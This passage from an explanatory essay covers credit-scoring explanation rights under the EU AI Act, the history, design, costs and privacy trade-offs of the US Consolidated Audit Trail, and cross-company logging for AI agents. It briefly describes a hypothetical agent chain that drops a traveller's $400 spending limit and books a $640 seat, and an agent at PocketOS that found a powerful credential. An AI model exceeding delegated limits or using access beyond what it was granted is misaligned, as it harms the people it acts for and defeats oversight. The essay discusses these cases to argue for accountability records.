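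Sometimes one person's case depends on other people's data. CK's expert wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers, so that she could check the explanation against other results. If an agency calculated a score on 1 March and deleted all records after six months, on 1 November it would have records from only four of those 12 months, and the applicant's own record would be missing. The Court of Justice's solution of sending other people's data to an authority or court works only if the data still exists.

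### Too heavy or too thin

Raposo, writing on Verfassungsblog, considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and thinks the delay just puts off the problem. She argues that complicated rules favour companies with "enough lawyers, money and time", and do little for fundamental rights if nobody can apply them consistently. The Good Lobby also doubts that rules this complicated can work as intended. The European Parliament and Council acknowledged that compliance had proved more burdensome than expected.

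Small lenders have the best case for this complaint. A lender with a few employees may have to train someone to oversee a score whose formula it can't see, and explain that score to its customers. The 2026 changes let smaller companies simplify some of their technical documentation and quality management, but don't reduce the duties on logs or oversight.

Consumer groups are more worried about what applicants will get. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. An article in Verdict about the draft proposal warned that a delay could put market speed above people's rights. The text of the Act gives good grounds for these concerns. A company can comply with the retention rule and still have no record of a refusal made seven months earlier,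 and older systems may be exempt from the duties altogether.

Both complaints can be right, because they concern different parts of the law. A lender could spend a great deal on assessments, training and documentation and still be unable to explain why it refused a particular customer. The Act's duties for credit scoring don't apply yet, so nobody has measured their cost or their benefit to applicants. In CK's case, the closest example so far, the larger failure was in enforcement. She had a final judgment in her favour, but for more than five years the company still didn't have to explain itself.

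A short list of required fields for credit scoring, like the one for biometric systems, would partly address each complaint. Providers would no longer have to guess what a regulator expects, and applicants would know what to ask for. The fields would be easy to store, since an agency already has the data and the formula version when it calculates a score. But lawmakers would also have to set a storage period, and so decide how much personal data about every applicant is worth keeping for the few who complain.

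## The Consolidated Audit Trail and tracing actions across firms

EU law does not require a credit agency and a bank to use the same case number, so an applicant may have to piece together two records. US stock markets had a similar problem on a much larger scale, because an order could pass through several firms in a fraction of a second. Their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), required a single database for the whole market, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). It covers orders for shares and stock options from start to finish, whether a person or a program decided to place them.

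### A crash that took months to explain

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by more than 1,000 points and recovered within the hour. Trading was already largely automated, and according to WatersTechnology's *The Consolidated Audit Trail faces an uncertain fate*, the authorities struggled to explain what had happened. The SEC and the futures markets regulator published their joint report on 30 September, almost five months later.

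According to the SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), some exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, kept separate audit trails with different fields and formats. Regulators couldn't practically follow an order that one firm had split up, combined with others and sent on. They often couldn't tell who the customer was, or even that two sets of orders came from the same customer. Another system, the electronic blue sheets, covered only completed trades and left out the time of execution. Crenshaw (2023), then an SEC commissioner, wrote that such limits had hindered the kind of reconstruction needed to understand the crash.

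The SEC proposed the CAT on 26 May 2010, only 20 days after the crash. The proposal, *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2010), fills 55 pages of the Federal Register, so work on it had probably begun before the crash and become more urgent because of it.

In its final rule of 2012, the SEC required the exchanges and FINRA to build the database together. It dropped some expensive demands in response to comments. Firms could report by 8 a.m. the next trading day instead of in real time, and they could use several formats. They also didn't have to keep one number on an order from start to finish, as long as the database could link the order's records afterwards. The SEC had first estimated that the system would cost $4 billion to create, assuming that everything would be built from scratch.

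The exchanges and FINRA declared the CAT fully implemented in July 2024, 14 years after the crash.

### One order, three firms

Suppose a customer asks Broker A to buy 500 shares. Broker A sends the order to Firm B, which sends it to an exchange. In simplified form, the reports might look like this:

| Time | Reported by | Event | Reporter's own order number | Hand-off number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
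| 10:15:02.114 | Broker A | Order received from customer | A-71 | – |
| 10:15:02.131 | Broker A | Order sent to Firm B | A-71 | H-5 |
| 10:15:02.128 | Firm B | Order received from Broker A | B-902 | H-5 |
| 10:15:02.140 | Firm B | Order sent to exchange | B-902 | H-88 |
| 10:15:02.143 | Exchange | Order received from Firm B | X-33 | H-88 |
| 10:15:02.144 | Exchange | 500 shares bought | X-33 | – |

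No number appears in all six reports. H-5 links A-71 to B-902, and H-88 links B-902 to X-33. The central database follows these links and gives the whole chain one identifier. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls this a "daisy chain approach". Each broker and exchange also keeps the same identifier in every market, as WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Consolidated Audit Trail Rule* explains.

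Firm B seems to have received the order three milliseconds before Broker A sent it, because their clocks differ slightly. The hand-off number establishes the sequence here, but it can't for unrelated orders. If an investigator suspects that one firm traded just ahead of another firm's customer, only the clocks can show who was first. A November 2026 SEC proposal would require most clocks to stay within 50 milliseconds of the federal time standard, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Two clocks could then be 100 milliseconds apart, which is a long time for a trading program. Clocks used only for manual orders could be off by a second.

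People's orders are harder to capture in other ways. Until 31 July 2030, brokers don't have to report certain orders and quotes that they call out on exchange floors. The SEC refused to make this exemption permanent, partly because floor brokers already carry electronic devices that hold much of the information.

Both sides report each hand-off, which makes mistakes easier to find. If Firm B recorded H-6 instead of H-5, two reports would have no match. If it reported nothing, Broker A's report would still show that an order had gone there. The records that Aegis keeps at an approval gate have no second source. Some trading firms want to stop reporting orders that the exchanges already report. That would save money, but the SEC has asked whether it would make the data less accurate.

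The timetable for corrections has five steps:

| Deadline after the trading day | Step |
|---|---|
| Day 1, 8 a.m. | Firms report their events |
| Day 1, noon | The database's operator tells firms about errors |
| Day 2, 8 a.m. | Regulators can see the raw data |
| Day 3, 8 a.m. | Firms send corrections |
| Day 6, 8 a.m. | Regulators can see the corrected, linked data |

After another crash, regulators would therefore get linked orders in about a week, although explaining the crash could take much longer. The chain is complete only if every firm in it reports its part. SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade body, wants changes to reduce "late to the lifecycle" errors, in which a missing record arrives after the rest of the order's records.

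In April 2026 the SEC was still asking whether the CAT should have to meet a specified error rate, and how to calculate one. Even a tiny error rate can leave many broken links. At 2024's volume of 154 trillion events, one error per million would mean about 600,000 errors every trading day.

### A customer database without names

The 2016 plan would have put customers' names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers in the database. Opponents saw the database as a target for hackers and a tool for warrantless surveillance. Chris Iacovella, head of the American Securities Association, called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*).

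The SEC gave way in stages on the personal data it required. In 2020 it dropped the requirement to collect individuals' social security numbers, full birth dates and account numbers. In February 2025 it stopped requiring Americans' names, addresses and birth years, and in January 2026 it let the audit trail's operators remove the personal data they already held.

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) now identifies customers by codes instead of names. A broker first converts a customer's social security number into an interim code. An isolated part of the system then converts that into a CAT Customer ID, which brokers never see. Someone who trades through two brokers gets the same ID at both, so regulators can trace all of that person's orders. This works less well for foreigners, who may give different brokers different identity documents and end up with several IDs.

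A regulator who needs a customer's name has to ask the broker. The SEC usually does this through the older blue sheet system, under which firms have ten business days to reply. Blue sheets don't contain the CAT's account codes or customer IDs, and the two systems share no other identifier, so regulators who have traced an order across three firms may still struggle to match it to a person.

Brokers and data companies have proposed a replacement in which a regulator sends the account code and the broker returns the name. This seems a better compromise than putting every investor's details in one place, since for most market surveillance regulators need to know only that two orders came from the same customer. But it depends on each broker answering promptly and keeping its records in order.

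### Ten times the data and a dispute over the bill

The early estimates were far too low:

| | 2016 estimate | Actual or budgeted figure |
|---|---|---|
| Records a year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion in 2024 |
| Annual cost | $55.8 million | $248 million in the first 2025 budget |
| | | $156 million in the 2026 budget |

The cost per record was lower than expected. The estimates imply about $3.80 per million records, while the first 2025 budget, divided by the 2024 volume, gives about $1.60. The estimates were further off on the number of records. The US options markets produced 8.8 billion price quotes on a typical day in January 2017 and 243.8 billion by March 2025. Firms can use computers to revise their quotes constantly at almost no cost, but each revision adds to the expense of storing the records.

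Under changes approved in March 2026, the operators may delete all data after three years and some options quotes after six months. The SEC (2026) estimated the savings from these changes at $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget, with roughly another $20 million to come. But the SEC generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so an investigation that starts in the fourth year may have to rely on whatever records the firms themselves have kept.

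The funding dispute has lasted longer. In 2023 the SEC approved a model that let exchanges pass their share of the cost on to brokers. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the model in July 2025, mainly because the SEC had not adequately justified letting exchanges pass on their share, as *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* explains. The court did not decide whether brokers should pay anything. The exchanges used reserves collected under the rejected model to keep the CAT running.

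An interim model from March 2026 splits the audit trail's cost for each trade equally between the exchange or FINRA, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. Exchanges may not add a new fee that passes their third directly to brokers, although they can still try to recover it through other charges. Opponents went back to the same court within days. In any case, the operators can't bill brokers under this model after 31 March 2028.

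Brokers therefore pay two-thirds of the cost, but they can only advise the committee that runs the CAT and have no vote on it. Each exchange has one vote, and FINRA complained in October 2025 that four groups of affiliated exchanges held 21 of the 27 votes. The committee decided how much data to collect while brokers paid for most of it, which may help explain the overruns. SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* blames "insular decision making", though its members have an obvious interest in paying less.

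On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the CAT. Exchanges and brokers would report much the same data directly to the SEC or a contractor, and Congress would fund the system. Legis1 lists Nasdaq, Cboe, FINRA, SIFMA and the trading firm Citadel among the supporters of public funding. The public can comment on the proposal until 25 January 2027.

Randall reports that the plan is meant to remove more than $100 million in annual operating costs, but shifting costs to Congress doesn't reduce them. The law requires the SEC to recover its budget through fees on the exchanges, which charge their brokers, who charge their customers. Investors could end up paying much as they do now. The main gain would be accountability, because Congress could question one agency about the cost instead of a committee of exchanges.

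### What an order record can prove

The CAT is the only source that gives regulators order-level data across all the stock and options markets. Its records of orders, changes and cancellations help them investigate spoofing, in which a trader places orders without intending to let them go through. Cancelled orders don't appear in the blue sheets, which record only trades. SEC staff also used CAT data to study the frenzied trading in GameStop shares in January 2021. The New York Stock Exchange has told the SEC that it needs the CAT's customer IDs to do its own regulatory work.

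It is harder to tell whether the benefits justify the cost. In its April 2026 review, the SEC asked the public whether the CAT was necessary for the agency's work and whether other sources would be enough, which suggests that it lacked a clear measure of what the system had achieved.

The CAT also can't show why someone placed an order, because its reports have no field for a reason. Suppose a program offers 50,000 shares for sale, the price dips, the program buys 1,000 shares at the lower price, and two seconds later it cancels the offer. That could be spoofing, or the program could have withdrawn its offer because the news had changed. The innocent explanation becomes less likely if the same thing happens 200 times in a month, but to find the reason, an investigator has to get the program's code, its settings and the staff's messages from the firm. If an AI agent placed the orders, the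 investigator would also need its instructions and the version of the model.

For example, the joint report traced the start of the 2010 crash to an automated program that was selling stock-index futures for a large investor. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Even a complete record of its orders would not have contained that instruction. The CAT wouldn't have contained the orders either, because it doesn't cover futures.

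### AI agents that work across companies

AI agents can now create similar chains in ordinary business. Suppose a traveller asks one company's AI agent to change a flight for no more than $400. That agent contacts a travel agency's agent, which books a seat through an airline's system for $640. Each company has a log, but the traveller wants to know at which step the limit was lost.

In September 2026, Duraphe warned in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* that companies often discover only during an incident that they can't tell what an agent did or who authorised it. MCP, the usual way to connect agents to tools and data, has no built-in standard for tracing or logging. But its July 2026 release added central authorisation, which lets a company use the same service that manages its employees' logins to decide which agents may use which systems, and to withdraw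 that access later.

Duraphe considers this a real improvement, and it would have been useful at PocketOS, where an agent found a powerful credential in a file. But permission to connect is only part of the record. The airline may know that the travel agency's agent was allowed to book seats without knowing who asked for a particular seat or how much they had agreed to pay.

Compared with stock orders, such a chain lacks most of what makes tracing possible:

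| Ingredient | Stock and options orders | AI agents across companies |
|---|---|---|
| Shared identifiers | Both sides report the same hand-off number | MCP has no built-in tracing standard, so companies have to agree on their own |
| Common format | Detailed reporting specifications, though firms may still use several formats | Optional standards, which each company may use differently |
| Duty to report | Exchanges and brokers must report every order | No general duty, although some laws require a company to keep its own logs |
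| Body that holds the data | One central database, open to regulators | None |

Agents also need a record that the CAT was never designed to hold. When a broker receives an order, the law already determines much of what the broker and the customer owe each other. An agent's authority may exist only in a sentence that somebody typed, and it can change each time one agent passes the work to another. Wee (2026), in *Trust by design*, argues that accountability for agents means verifying the "chain of actions, tool use and delegated permissions" behind what they do for people. For the flight, the permissions might look like this:

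| From | To | Permission passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller | Assistant | Move the flight, for up to $400 |
| Assistant | Travel agency's agent | Move the flight |
| Travel agency's agent | Airline | Book this seat for $640 |

The limit disappeared at the second step, so the company that runs the assistant has the most to explain. Without this table, the travel agency and the airline could each truthfully say they had followed their instructions, and the traveller would have no way to show where the mistake happened.

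Software could check such records to make sure that no agent passes on more authority than it received. It would have to add up the permissions an agent gives out, as well as compare each one with the agent's own. If the assistant asked two agents to find a flight and gave each a limit of $400, each limit alone would pass the check, but together the agents could spend $800.

A central database of everything that agents do would probably be a mistake. It would hold people's travel, purchases and correspondence, which are more revealing than share orders, and judging by the CAT's history, the volume of data would exceed any early estimate. The daisy chain is a more promising model because it doesn't need a central database or a number that every company recognises. Two companies only have to agree on a number for the hand-off between them, and both have to store that number with the permission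 passed on in the hand-off. Each could keep its own records and produce them when a court or regulator asked, much as brokers would supply names under the proposed replacement for the blue sheets.

Someone would still have to make companies keep the records and answer requests. The SEC could order the CAT because US exchanges and brokers must register with it to do business, and even then the system took 12 years to complete. An airline, a travel agency and an AI company usually share no regulator with similar powers. It would be easier to begin with payments and lending, where companies often need a licence and a regulator could make the hand-off record a condition of that licence.
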